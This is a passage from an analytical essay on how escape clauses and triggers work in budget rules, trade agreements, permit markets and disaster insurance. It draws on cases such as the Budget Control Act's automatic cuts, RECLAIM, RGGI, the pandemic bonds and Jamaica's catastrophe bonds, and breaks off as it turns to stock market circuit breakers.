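Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, partly blames the threat of automatic cuts. The cuts were more than a year away and spared some of the largest benefit programmes. Within a month of starting work, committee members were discussing how to undo the cuts. Suppose a member would lose 10 points of support by compromising and 30 if the automatic cuts took effect. She compromises if she is sure the cuts will happen. If she thinks Congress has a 70% chance of cancelling them, her expected loss from holding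 out is only 9 points, so she holds out.

The threat of automatic cuts also pushes people towards a compromise only if they prefer the compromise to the cuts, and not everyone did. In *Go Ahead, Pull the Trigger*, Suderman (2011) argued before the committee had finished that it should let the cuts happen, because they might be the best hope of controlling spending. Gramm-Rudman had run into the same problem. In an editorial, the Los Angeles Times (1989) complained that politicians were willingly falling back on what had been designed as a "doomsday device". The Cato Institute saw the automatic cuts as a chance for President George H. W. Bush to reduce the deficit without raising taxes.

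A more painful threat might still have failed. Thurber gives more weight to the disagreement between the parties. Republicans on the committee offered $300 billion in new tax revenue, which was too much for colleagues who had pledged never to raise taxes and too little for the Democrats.

Congress had more success with closing military bases. *Congress and the Ulysses Solution*, from Georgetown University's Government Affairs Institute, describes how an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, and Congress had to vote on the whole list without changing it. This worked through five rounds of closures because, according to the institute, only members who lost a base wanted to reopen the list. Everyone else risked losing one if they did. Both parties, however, had reasons to want the 2011 cuts changed.

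The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists laws from 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 that raised the spending limits. For 2018, Congress added $80 billion for defence and $63 billion for other programmes, in each case more than the automatic cuts were meant to take. It often paid for such increases partly by prolonging a milder and less visible set of automatic cuts, which apply to programmes that don't need annual approval. Those cuts exempt Social Security and take only 2% from Medicare. Congress originally planned to end them in 2021 but has since extended them to 2032.

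### Promises that nobody believes

The main reply to the no-exit position is that a promise doesn't constrain anyone if everyone expects it to be broken. Brookings' *The Perils of Automatic Budgeting* gives an extreme example. In 1978 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Harry Byrd requiring that, from 1981, federal spending "shall not exceed its receipts", but the government ran a deficit in all but four of the next thirty years or so. The article argues that future voters and their representatives may not feel obliged to respect decisions made before their time.

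Roll Call's *Super Committee Was Never About Deficit Reduction* (2011) asked why the Budget Control Act did not require a supermajority to change the automatic cuts. That might have helped, but the Senate already needed 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most such changes, and it repeatedly reached that number. A legislature can make its promises harder to break, but it can usually repeal the rules that do so.

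A harsher promise can also be less believable. Schelling observes that a threat can be too large only if its size makes people doubt it, as they might doubt a threat of a long prison sentence for overstaying a parking meter. Similarly, the more houses on the flood plain, the more suffering the government would have to ignore, and the less likely people are to believe it will refuse relief. A currency peg can even collapse because people expect it to.

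If people don't believe a strict rule will be kept, it can be worse than a modest exception. In the flood example, families build if they think the chance of relief is above 3/4, regardless of the law. The government then pays for the damage, as it would under a written exception, but it has no rule about who qualifies, how much they get, or whether they may rebuild in the same place. In the central-bank example, letting the government overrule the banker with a moderate penalty worked better than forbidding it, even assuming that a government in a deep slump would obey the ban.

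## Does an exit weaken a commitment or keep it alive?

Defenders of escape clauses expect parties with an exit to promise more and keep their promises longer, while opponents expect those parties to use the exit instead of keeping their promises. Trade agreements, permit markets and budget rules have had exits for long enough to test both predictions. But the exits were not assigned at random, and the parties that wanted one may already have differed from those that did not.

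### Anti-dumping laws and lower tariffs

The most heavily used exit in world trade is the anti-dumping duty, an extra tariff on goods that a foreign company sells below their normal price and that injure a domestic industry. Between 1995 and 2006, governments opened more than 2,900 anti-dumping investigations. A government needs a domestic law and procedure for such cases before it can impose the duty, so only some countries can use this exit.

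Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, use this difference to test whether an exit makes countries commit to more. But a government keen on trade might pass an anti-dumping law and cut its tariffs without the law causing the cuts. They also find that joining the WTO prompts countries to pass the law. To account for both problems, they model a country's decision to adopt the law along with its later behaviour. After this correction, countries with an anti-dumping law are significantly more likely to join the WTO. They also accept tighter limits on their tariffs and charge lower tariffs.

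This is the best evidence that an exit can deepen a commitment, but the correction behind it depends on its assumptions holding. It usually requires a factor that leads governments to adopt the law but doesn't otherwise affect their tariffs, and such factors are hard to find. Lower tariffs also don't guarantee less protection, because anti-dumping duties are added on top of them. If a country cuts its tariff from 12% to 6% on a hundred products, then adds a 60% duty on five of them, its average tariff rises to 9%, which undoes half the cut. Ten such duties would bring the average back to 12%.

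Critics of flexibility, as Kucik (2010) describes them in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, suspect that governments merely replace tariffs with barriers that are harder to see. Evidence from the European Union is mixed. The economist Tobias Ketterer found significantly larger tariff cuts for products that had already been through an anti-dumping investigation, which suggests that anti-dumping duties had reduced the industries' resistance to the cuts. But larger cuts in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, also made later anti-dumping investigations more likely.

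Two agreements that Turkey signed in 1998 show how hard it is to separate the explanations. Both abolished tariffs on industrial goods within three years. The agreement with Slovakia restricted all five usual exits, while the one with Hungary restricted only two. Hungary faced more competition from Turkish imports, so it may have signed only because the terms were looser. But Kucik also points out that Hungary had the larger market and therefore more bargaining power. It might have signed the stricter agreement if Turkey had insisted.

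If exits such as special protection keep an agreement alive by relieving pressure at the worst moments, governments should use them when imports surge. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested this on US policy from 1997 to 2006 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in import growth raised the chance of an anti-dumping duty by 35%. This fits the safety-valve explanation, but it would also happen if the government simply gave in to lobbying, since industries complain most when imports surge.

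A better test is a crisis that hits every country, because each government then has an excuse to protect its industries and the whole system is at risk. Davis and Pelc (2017), in *Cooperation in Hard Times*, expected governments to show more restraint in protecting their industries during a widespread crisis than when only their own country was in trouble. Industry data from 1996 to 2011 supported this. Easy exits evidently didn't set off a general turn to protection, even after the 2008 financial crisis.

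### The official escape clause

The WTO's formal escape clause, the safeguard, is much harder to use than anti-dumping duties because it requires proof of serious injury and the tariff normally applies to every exporter. From 1995 to 2006, anti-dumping investigations were about nine times as common as safeguard and anti-subsidy investigations combined.

Governments that used safeguards also tended to lose when exporters challenged them. The legal scholar Alan Sykes pointed out in *The Safeguards Mess* (2003) that WTO judges had ruled against every safeguard they had reviewed. They ruled against US steel tariffs later that year, and President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs after 21 months instead of the planned three years. Rulings have since become less one-sided. In 2021, for example, a WTO panel rejected China's complaint about US safeguards on solar panels.

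Strict terms therefore kept safeguards rare, but governments could use anti-dumping duties instead. Those duties require no compensation, and a government can renew them every five years if its own investigators find that the need persists. Someone who studied only safeguards would conclude that a strict, closely supervised exit had preserved the rule, when some of the protection had moved to anti-dumping duties.

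Safeguards are becoming popular again. According to *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), WTO members opened a record 34 investigations in 2002, but only 4 in 2022 and 14 in 2025. By June 2026, they had already opened 21 that year. Steel accounts for much of the activity. SteelOrbis' *WTO reviews safeguard measures with focus on steel products* (2026) reports that 12 of the 38 safeguard actions on a WTO committee's April agenda concerned steel and other metals.

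### A permit market without a valve

The RECLAIM permit market in the Los Angeles area shows what can happen when a cap has no proper exit. The region's air-pollution regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), started it in 1994. The market covered about 350 power plants, refineries and factories, and was meant to cut their emissions of smog-forming nitrogen oxides from 105 tons a day to 27 by 2003. Companies received free credits that expired after a year. The rules prohibited individual exemptions from the cap (variances).

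For several years the cap barely constrained anyone, because the regulator had issued too many credits. South Coast AQMD's *RECLAIM* (2007) says that 37% of them went unused in the first year. Companies bought credits because that was cheaper than installing equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency's review, *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), reports that by 1998 they were investing in pollution controls at about a fifth of the rate expected when the programme began.

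In the summer of 2000, California ran short of electricity. Drought had reduced the supply of hydropower from the Northwest, and old, dirty power plants around Los Angeles ran far more than planned, so they needed credits for the extra pollution. South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) calculates that power producers had about 14% of that year's allocation but made 67% of the purchases of credits expiring in December. They could pass the cost on to electricity buyers, but many of the factories bidding against them could not pass it on to their own customers.

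The average prices below come from South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002) and the following year's audit (2003). The highest single price was $124,000 a ton, in February 2001.

| Credits for nitrogen oxides | Average price per ton |
|---|---|
| For 1999, sold in 1999 | $1,827 |
| For 2000, sold in 2000 | $45,609 |
| For 2000, sold in 2001 | $59,199 |
| For 2001, sold in 2002 | $3,866 |

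RECLAIM did have a trigger, at an average price of $15,000 a ton, but it only required the regulator to review the programme within six months and propose amendments. It released no credits. Prices jumped in June 2000, the regulator's board asked for options in October, and staff made recommendations in January. The board changed the rules in May 2001, almost a year after the jump.

South Coast AQMD removed the power producers from the RECLAIM market and ordered them to install pollution controls, but let them pay a fee for emissions above their allocations. According to its *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003), prices fell at once, and two years later the board began preparing to let the power producers back in.

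Having no exit did not protect the cap. Total emissions exceeded it by more than 5% in 2000, even though companies other than power producers stayed well below their share. The ban on variances also failed. In its 2007 report, South Coast AQMD admits that it needed "creative enforcement mechanisms" to avoid shutting down companies that couldn't afford or find credits. If it had promised to sell extra credits at $15,000, it would have limited the price to about a third of the 2000 average. Emissions would still have exceeded the cap, but under terms that everyone knew beforehand.

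Someone who favours strict caps could reply that this one was never strict, since cheap credits had given companies little reason to prepare. Companies did respond to high prices. From January 2001 to June 2003, 39 facilities applied to install equipment that would cut emissions by over 2,800 tons a year. But new rules forced some of them to install it, so nobody can tell how much of the investment high prices alone would have produced. Equipment also takes time to approve and build, and a price spike can bankrupt a company before the equipment is running.

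A price ceiling might have responded partly to manipulation. Generators with plants in the region paid significantly more for credits than other buyers did, which is consistent with the suspicion that some used expensive credits to justify higher electricity prices. The EPA thought the regulator should have had contingency measures ready, with triggers for using them. But its review relied mainly on interviews with just over 20 people, and the regulator disagreed with many of their views.

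The market continued after the emergency but later lost political support. In 2017, the board voted 7 to 6 to replace it with conventional limits on each source, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California regulators approve smog plan with tougher refinery rules* (2017). Critics said the market had let refineries avoid readily available controls.

The market was still running in 2026, during the slow changeover. South Coast AQMD's *Hybrid Stationary Source Committee Meeting* (2026) puts 2024 nitrogen oxide emissions at 20% below the cap, but the price has exceeded the $15,000 trigger every year since 2021, and credits for 2026 averaged $37,000. The board reviewed the matter in 2022 and changed nothing, and staff now recommend no further review. The trigger has never been adjusted for inflation, unlike a similar threshold in state law, which has reached $58,802.

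### Reserves that release permits by rule

In later permit markets, regulators decided in advance how many extra permits to release and when. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which caps carbon dioxide from power plants in the northeastern US, has used its reserve of extra permits most often. If the price in a regular auction reaches the trigger price, the states sell permits from the reserve in the same auction.

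| Market | Trigger for releasing permits | Maximum release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGGI | $4 in 2014, rising to $13 in 2021 and by 7% a year after that | 5 million in 2014, 10 million a year until 2020, then 10% of the cap | Used in five auctions by the end of 2024 |
| California carbon market | $40 to $50 in 2013, rising every year | A fixed reserve, in tiers | Not needed by the end of 2025 |
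| EU carbon market | Fewer than 400 million surplus permits, or a sharp and lasting price rise | Usually 100 million a year | No release by the end of 2025 |
| EU market for road and heating fuel | €45 in 2020 prices, for two months | 20 million per release | Not yet in operation |

RGGI sold all 5 million reserve permits in March 2014, at $4.00, and all 10 million in September 2015, at $6.02. These sales added permits equal to about 5% and 11% of the cap. Once the 2015 reserve was gone, the price rose to $7.50 in the next auction, so a limited reserve couldn't hold the price down for long. But the price then fell to $2.53 by mid-2017 without further intervention.

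The states later lowered their caps to absorb permits that companies had saved, which took back some of what the reserve had added. In 2017 they agreed to cut the cap by another 30% between 2020 and 2030. In 2025 they agreed to tighten it further, with two reserves from 2027 that open at $19.50 and $29.25. The states strengthened both the valve and the commitment, although cheap natural gas had also made the earlier caps easier to meet.

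RGGI's reserve didn't keep every state in the programme. Virginia left at the end of 2023, after its governor attacked the programme as a hidden tax on electricity users. A price reserve limits permit prices, but it doesn't address a government's objection to paying for permits at all.

California's carbon market, which is separate from RECLAIM, is less informative because its price has stayed well below the reserve's trigger price. The reserve may have reassured people, or it may have made no difference.

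The EU's Market Stability Reserve has so far tightened the commitment. Since 2019 it has withheld permits from auction, usually equal to 24% of the surplus, whenever the surplus exceeds 833 million permits. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled most of the permits in the reserve. The permit price rose from under €10 in early 2018 to just over €100 for a short time in 2023, but tighter caps and expensive gas also contributed.

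The EU's new market for road and heating fuel has a price trigger, but each release would add only about 2% to the first year's cap. This did not reassure governments that feared high fuel prices, and the EU postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. A weak safety valve may be one reason politicians look for another way out of a commitment.

### Escape clauses in budget rules

EU countries are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3% of GDP and their public debt below 60%, or reduce the debt if it is higher. In 2011 the EU added a general escape clause for severe downturns. It first used the clause in March 2020, when the pandemic began, letting governments borrow heavily without breaking the rules.

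Ending the suspension proved harder. The European Commission had said it would look mainly at whether economic activity had returned to its pre-pandemic level. Activity reached that level around the end of 2021, but Russia then invaded Ukraine, energy prices soared, and the Commission kept the clause active through 2023. The second shock was real, but it was not the original reason for the suspension.

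The EU brought its limits back in 2024 and soon opened deficit procedures against seven countries, but by then it had rewritten the rules to give each country its own spending path. The old rules had not worked well even before the exit. According to the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, governments had complied only a little over half the time since 1998.

The EU soon opened a second exit. In July 2025 it activated national escape clauses for fifteen countries that wanted to spend more on defence, and it later did the same for Germany. Each country may exceed its normal spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. A country that used the full amount for four years would add roughly 6% of GDP to its debt. The clauses clearly limit the size and duration of the extra spending, but the threat that justifies it may well continue after 2028.

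Germany's borrowing limit shows that outside verification by a court can stop a government from stretching an exit beyond its purpose, but can't stop a large enough majority from changing the rule. The constitution allows extra borrowing in an emergency. In 2021 the government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, and the Constitutional Court struck this down in 2023 because the government had not shown how the spending related to the emergency. In March 2025, parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending above 1% of GDP, with no end date.

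Comparisons across countries don't settle whether escape clauses help. In *Flexible Fiscal Rules and Countercyclical Fiscal Policy* (2017), Martine Guerguil, Pierre Mandon and René Tapsoba matched countries that had various kinds of budget rule with similar countries that didn't. They found no clear effect of escape clauses on whether governments spend more in booms or in slumps. But they tested economic stabilisation, and a government could stabilise the economy well while ignoring its debt limit.

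Even a direct test of compliance could mislead. Suppose a government overspends in three years out of ten. If it gains an escape clause that covers those three years, its compliance record becomes perfect without any change in its spending.

An exit can also require someone else's consent. In *Optimal Fiscal Limits with Overrides* (2019), Stephen Coate and Ross Milton study a voter who sets a spending limit before she knows how much spending she will want. A politician who may prefer to spend more can ask her to override the limit.

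Suppose she wants spending of 100 in a normal year and 140 in a bad one, dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, and sets the limit at 100. A politician who always wants 10 more than she does will get nothing extra in a normal year. In a bad year he will propose 150, and she will accept because 150 is much closer to 140 than the limit is. But a politician who wants as much as possible can use the school superintendent's strategy from the earlier example and propose 180. That is as far from 140 as the limit is, so the override gains her nothing. Requiring her consent prevents unnecessary exits, but it doesn't ensure that necessary ones are the right size.

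### Which exits left the rule standing

The cost of an exit seems to matter, but raising it does little good if a cheaper exit stays open. Companies in RGGI pay at least the trigger price for every extra permit, and they have no easier exit within the programme. A safeguard is also costly, but a government that finds it too expensive can often use an anti-dumping duty instead.

Time limits have worked best where nobody had to decide to restart the normal rule. RGGI stops selling reserve permits when the price falls or the year's supply runs out. By contrast, the EU had to judge when to end its general escape clause, and it delayed doing so for a new reason. Anti-dumping duties expire after five years unless the government that benefits from them renews them.

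The evidence for outside verification is more mixed. It helped in Germany, where the court didn't gain from the extra borrowing. In the EU, national governments approve one another's escape clauses, and sixteen of the twenty-seven asked for the same exception within a few months. WTO judges are more independent, but their strictness may have encouraged governments to avoid safeguards altogether.

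To settle the question, researchers would need to follow parties that made the same promise through the same shock, with only some of them given an exit for reasons unrelated to how much they wanted one. Local spending limits offer the best opportunity. A state could pick some districts by lot to get override votes several years before the others. Researchers would then compare total spending and debt over the whole period, including money that districts raised through fees or other ways around the limit. They would also need to check whether districts with an override had accepted a lower limit in the first place, because a lower limit can restrain spending more than a higher one even if it is broken more often.

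## Can a trigger be written that fires when it should?

An exit is useful only if its trigger opens it in a crisis and at no other time. A clause that raises wages in line with inflation is not a crisis trigger, because it operates every year. A threshold that leads only to a discussion, like the credit price at which RECLAIM's regulator had to review the programme, hardly counts either.

A trigger can fail by giving a false alarm or by missing a crisis. Making it sensitive enough to miss fewer crises usually produces more false alarms, so the designer has to decide how likely a crisis must be before the fallback starts.

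### How likely is likely enough

Let $p$ be the probability of a crisis, given the evidence so far. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the harm that the fallback would have prevented in a crisis. Firing costs $(1-p)F$ on average and waiting costs $pM$, so it is better to fire when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{M}$$

If a false alarm costs 5 and a missed crisis costs 100, the designer should fire whenever $p$ is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

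Suppose a crisis occurs in 1% of weeks, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those weeks but also in 5% of ordinary ones. Over 10,000 weeks, the sign appears in 90 of the 100 crisis weeks and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary weeks, so the probability of a crisis when it appears is 90/585, or about 15%. If a missed crisis does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 5, the trigger should still fire whenever the sign appears, even though about 85% of its alarms will be false. The false alarms and the ten missed crises would do 3,475 units of harm in total, compared with 10,000 if the trigger never fired.

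People who live through five or six false alarms for every real one may still conclude that the trigger is broken and ask for a second sign before it fires. If the second sign is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, requiring both lowers the total cost to 2,024. Requiring a third sign raises the cost to 2,716, because the trigger then misses more crises without preventing many more false alarms. A trigger that needs six signs misses 47 of the 100 crises and has a total cost of 4,686, which is higher than with one sign.

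The threshold also depends on whose losses $F$ and $M$ include. A government that receives money when the trigger fires loses little from a false alarm, so it wants a low threshold. An investor who provides the money loses nothing from a missed crisis, so they want to be certain that there is a crisis before paying. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan describe this conflict in epidemic insurance in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*. Recipients want as much money as possible, quickly and with few conditions, while investors may demand indisputable proof.

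### What can set a trigger off

| Trigger | Example | Speed | Ease of manipulation | Fit to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Air pressure at the centre of a hurricane | Hours or days | Very hard if an outsider measures it | Only as good as the link between the quantity and the damage |
| Market price | Permit price reaching a ceiling | Immediate | Possible for large traders | Good for costs that the price reflects, poor for others |
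| Count of events | Deaths from a disease | Days or weeks | Possible for whoever does the counting | Close, but misses whatever nobody records |
| Declaration by an independent body | WHO emergency | Varies with the body's willingness to act | Possible through political pressure | Potentially the best, since the body can consider everything |
| Self-judging | A government's claim that a tariff protects its security | Immediate | Very easy | Depends on the honesty of the party that benefits |

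None of these triggers measures the harm itself. Ordinary insurers do, by sending someone to assess the loss, but Madhav and colleagues note that the resulting payments typically take months or even years. A payment that depends on a measured quantity can arrive in days or weeks.

Counts can also lag behind the harm. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays out after 20 deaths from the Nipah virus. Forty people catch it, 20 recover, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later. The policy pays only after that last death, when the outbreak is over.

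### What the pandemic bonds required

Donors were slow to send money when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014. The World Bank therefore arranged insurance for the world's poorest countries, partly by selling $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. Investors earned interest on the bonds but would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six:

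- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- at least 250 cases;
- at least 250 deaths in countries that the Bank lends to;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- exponential growth in the number of cases in those countries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020. The 12-week wait ruled out any payment before late March. Cases first met the growth condition on March 31, but the calculation also needed data from the following week. On April 17, 11 weeks after the WHO's declaration, the firm responsible for the calculation announced that the outbreak had met every condition. The insurance then paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to help 64 countries. The last of the money went out by the end of September.

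The Bank notes that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, or 0.62% of the world total. But Meenan observes in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries. Countries with few laboratories also tend to detect a smaller share of their cases. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, so the insurance was a good buy in hindsight. It was much less useful for containing an outbreak early, when a response can cost far less. WHO estimates quoted by Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) in *The devil's in the detail* put the cost of an effective response to Ebola in 2014 at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

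The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. About 1,700 people had died by July 2019, but the insurance also required 20 deaths in a second country, and neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few. Investors had asked whether bodies carried across a border would count towards this requirement, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

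Most reviewers concluded that the conditions were too strict. The research described in LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019) found only two outbreaks since 2006 that would have met them. Meenan puts much of the blame on the growth condition, which made the trigger slow and hard to follow, though it probably also reduced the premium by making a payout less likely. Madhav and colleagues agree that the trigger was too complex, but argue that the Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so critics of the Congo decision should have attacked that purpose and not the trigger. This is fair to the people who wrote the conditions, but requiring 20 deaths in a second country meant that the money would arrive after the best time to stop an epidemic from crossing the border. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in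 July 2020.

### One bond and two hurricanes

Jamaica's catastrophe bond has a much simpler trigger. The World Bank issued the $150 million bond in 2024 to cover four hurricane seasons. The trigger divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. If a storm passes through a box with its pressure at or below the threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the money, and more if the pressure is lower.

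In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* reports that the storm's pressure was 959 millibars at its closest, while the two boxes it crossed required pressures of 950 and 940 or lower for a payout. A neighbouring box required only 960. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north.

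Jamaica received nothing from its catastrophe bond after Hurricane Beryl, although the authorities had declared the whole island a disaster area (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). In *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (2024), Ahmed and Rambarran called for combining measurements with softer triggers. A declared state of emergency is one example, but if Jamaica's own government made the declaration, it would partly control the payout, and investors would presumably charge more.

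Meenan thinks the bond worked as intended. Its designers expected it to pay about once in 42 years, and Beryl was only the fifth most costly storm of the previous 25 years relative to GDP. The government also had other money available, including $26.9 million from a regional insurer and a $207 million credit line that it apparently didn't use. Meenan relied on an early estimate of damage and losses, 1.1% of GDP. The Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Survey Says Economy Remained on Course In 2024 Despite Significant Setbacks* gives the later official figure, 1.9%. Meenan's conclusion still holds, because that is less than the 2.6% that Hurricane Dean cost in 2007. But a small change in Beryl's path could have produced a payout for much the same damage.

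Hurricane Melissa, the strongest storm on record to hit Jamaica, struck in October 2025. The same bond paid in full, and the firm responsible confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The trigger fired when it should have, but the bond covered only about 1.2% of Melissa's total cost, which was $12.2 billion, or 56.7% of GDP, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). A better trigger could not have increased the payout, because Jamaica had not bought more cover.

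Air pressure is also a poor guide to rain. Tropical Storm Nicole in 2010 was much too weak to trigger a bond like this, but its floods cost Jamaica 1.8% of GDP, almost as much as Beryl did. Jamaica now has separate insurance for heavy rain, which paid $21.1 million after Melissa.

After both storms, Jamaica kept the same type of trigger. Its new bond, issued in May 2026, provides $200 million of cover and has a 3.86% chance of paying something in any year, compared with 2.34% for the old one. A different firm calculated the new figure, so the two may not be fully comparable. Investors receive a margin of $13.5 million a year for taking on expected losses of about $5 million. That price is high, but the bond can pay quickly and neither side can easily dispute the trigger.

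### Emergency declarations by the WHO

The WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an extraordinary event threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General and the committee of outside experts who advise on the decision can consider factors that nobody has yet been able to quantify, which a formula cannot do.

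This made a difference in May 2026, when Ebola spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo. Uganda had two confirmed cases, one of them fatal. The WHO's Director-General declared an emergency on May 17 without waiting for the committee to meet, partly because unexplained deaths suggested a larger outbreak and because no approved vaccine existed for this type of Ebola. The pandemic bonds would not have paid out until there were 250 confirmed deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. The alarm proved justified, since the WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations for the epidemic in late November.

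The WHO has been much slower at other times. In 2014 it declared an emergency only after Ebola had killed nearly 1,000 people in West Africa. During the next big outbreak in Congo, its committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. Madhav and colleagues cite research that found the committees applied their criteria inconsistently. They also warn that when the decision rests on judgement, political concerns can influence it, such as economic damage to the affected country.

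In September 2025, amended rules added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an infectious disease must need rapid international action. It must also be spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The WHO decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet these criteria. The United States rejected the amendments (South Centre, 2025), so they do not bind it.

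The extra level lets the WHO distinguish a dangerous regional outbreak from a pandemic like COVID-19. It does little to speed up declarations, because the WHO has hesitated most over whether to declare an emergency at all. An intermediate level below the existing emergency would have addressed that delay more directly.

Attaching money to a declaration can make it less reliable. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a $500 million fund that its own committee can use after the WHO declares an emergency. Officials who know that a declaration will release money may be more willing to make one, or less willing if they fear accusations of bias. Madhav and colleagues think this is especially troublesome when the body making the declaration also receives some of the money. The WHO received some of the pandemic insurance money in 2020.

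### Can a country judge its own emergency?

Article XXI of the GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, allows a government to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or take place during a war "or other emergency in international relations". If the words "which it considers" also apply to these conditions, the government alone decides whether the trigger has been met. In 1975, for example, Sweden limited shoe imports on the grounds that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

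For decades, no panel of trade judges ruled on how far a government could judge its own security claims. The first ruling came in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its exports from crossing Russian territory. Russia and the United States argued that the panel had no power to review a security claim, but the panel held that judges can check whether an emergency exists, while the government decides what it needs to do about it. The government must still act in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met this test.

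In 2020, a panel applied the same approach to a similar clause on intellectual property. It accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but not that this explained Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated a Qatari broadcaster's programmes. In 2022, another panel ruled against the United States' 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found that global overproduction was not an emergency in international relations.

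These rulings sensibly divide the decision between panels and governments. A government that wants to protect an industry gains by declaring a false emergency, while foreign exporters bear the losses, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether there is an emergency. It probably knows more than a panel about how to respond. But a strict reading of "emergency" could miss real dangers that build up slowly in peacetime, such as reliance on a hostile country for medicines.

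The rulings are also hard to enforce. The United States rejected the 2022 ruling and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking appointments, so the ruling never took effect. In practice, a powerful country that refuses review still decides for itself whether the trigger has been met.

### Triggers in steps

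A designer can make a trigger hard to manipulate by tying it to something the parties don't control, such as the pressure inside a hurricane. But such measures are often only loosely correlated with the harm. Damage reports and expert judgement track the harm more closely, though they give the parties more to dispute and more opportunities to influence the result.

A graduated trigger, which starts a small response early and a larger one later, can reduce this conflict. In the earlier example, the full response cost 5 in a false alarm and prevented harm of 100 in a crisis. Suppose the designer can split it into a first step that costs 0.5 and prevents 20, and a second that costs 4.5 and prevents the other 80. The first step is worth taking if the probability of a crisis exceeds 2.4%, and the second if it exceeds 5.3%. At 4%, a graduated trigger would start the first step, while a single trigger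 would do nothing.

Smaller steps also make borderline cases less important. Jamaica's bond pays nothing until a storm reaches the threshold, and then at least $45 million. Suppose it paid nothing at 970 millibars and the full $150 million at 920, with the payment rising evenly in between. In a box with that schedule, Beryl's 959 millibars would have triggered a payment of $33 million. An error of one millibar would have changed that by only $3 million, so there would be less to gain from disputing a measurement. But the bond would pay out more often, so Jamaica would have to pay a higher premium or accept less money in some of the stronger storms.

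The steps don't all have to use the same type of trigger. The World Bank's pandemic insurance came with a smaller cash fund, which a committee could spend without waiting for the bonds' conditions to be met. The fund provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo that brought no insurance payout. Investors could accept the committee's discretion because it was not spending their money, and donors risked only a limited amount on its judgement. Such a fund can make up for some missed crises, but Madhav and colleagues know of no epidemic scheme that has a similar way to correct false alarms. They suggest putting unspent money from false alarms into the cash fund, though they expect this to be politically difficult.

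## Does a known trigger bring on the crisis?

Many triggers depend on quantities that participants can move, such as a share price or the cash a fund has left, unlike the hurricane that triggers a catastrophe bond. If the fallback would hurt these participants, they have a reason to act before it starts, and their actions can set it off. For example, an investor who expects a trading halt may sell while she still can, which lowers the price and brings the halt closer. Traders call this the magnet effect.

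A run on a fund can start without panic. Suppose a company keeps its payroll money in a fund that might freeze withdrawals. A freeze would cost the company 50, and moving the money elsewhere costs 1, so the company should leave once it thinks the chance of a freeze is above 2%. Each company that leaves drains cash from the fund and makes a freeze more likely for the rest.

### Closing the stock market

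A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount. US exchanges adopted one after the crash of October 1987, hoping that a pause would let investors gather information instead of selling in a panic.

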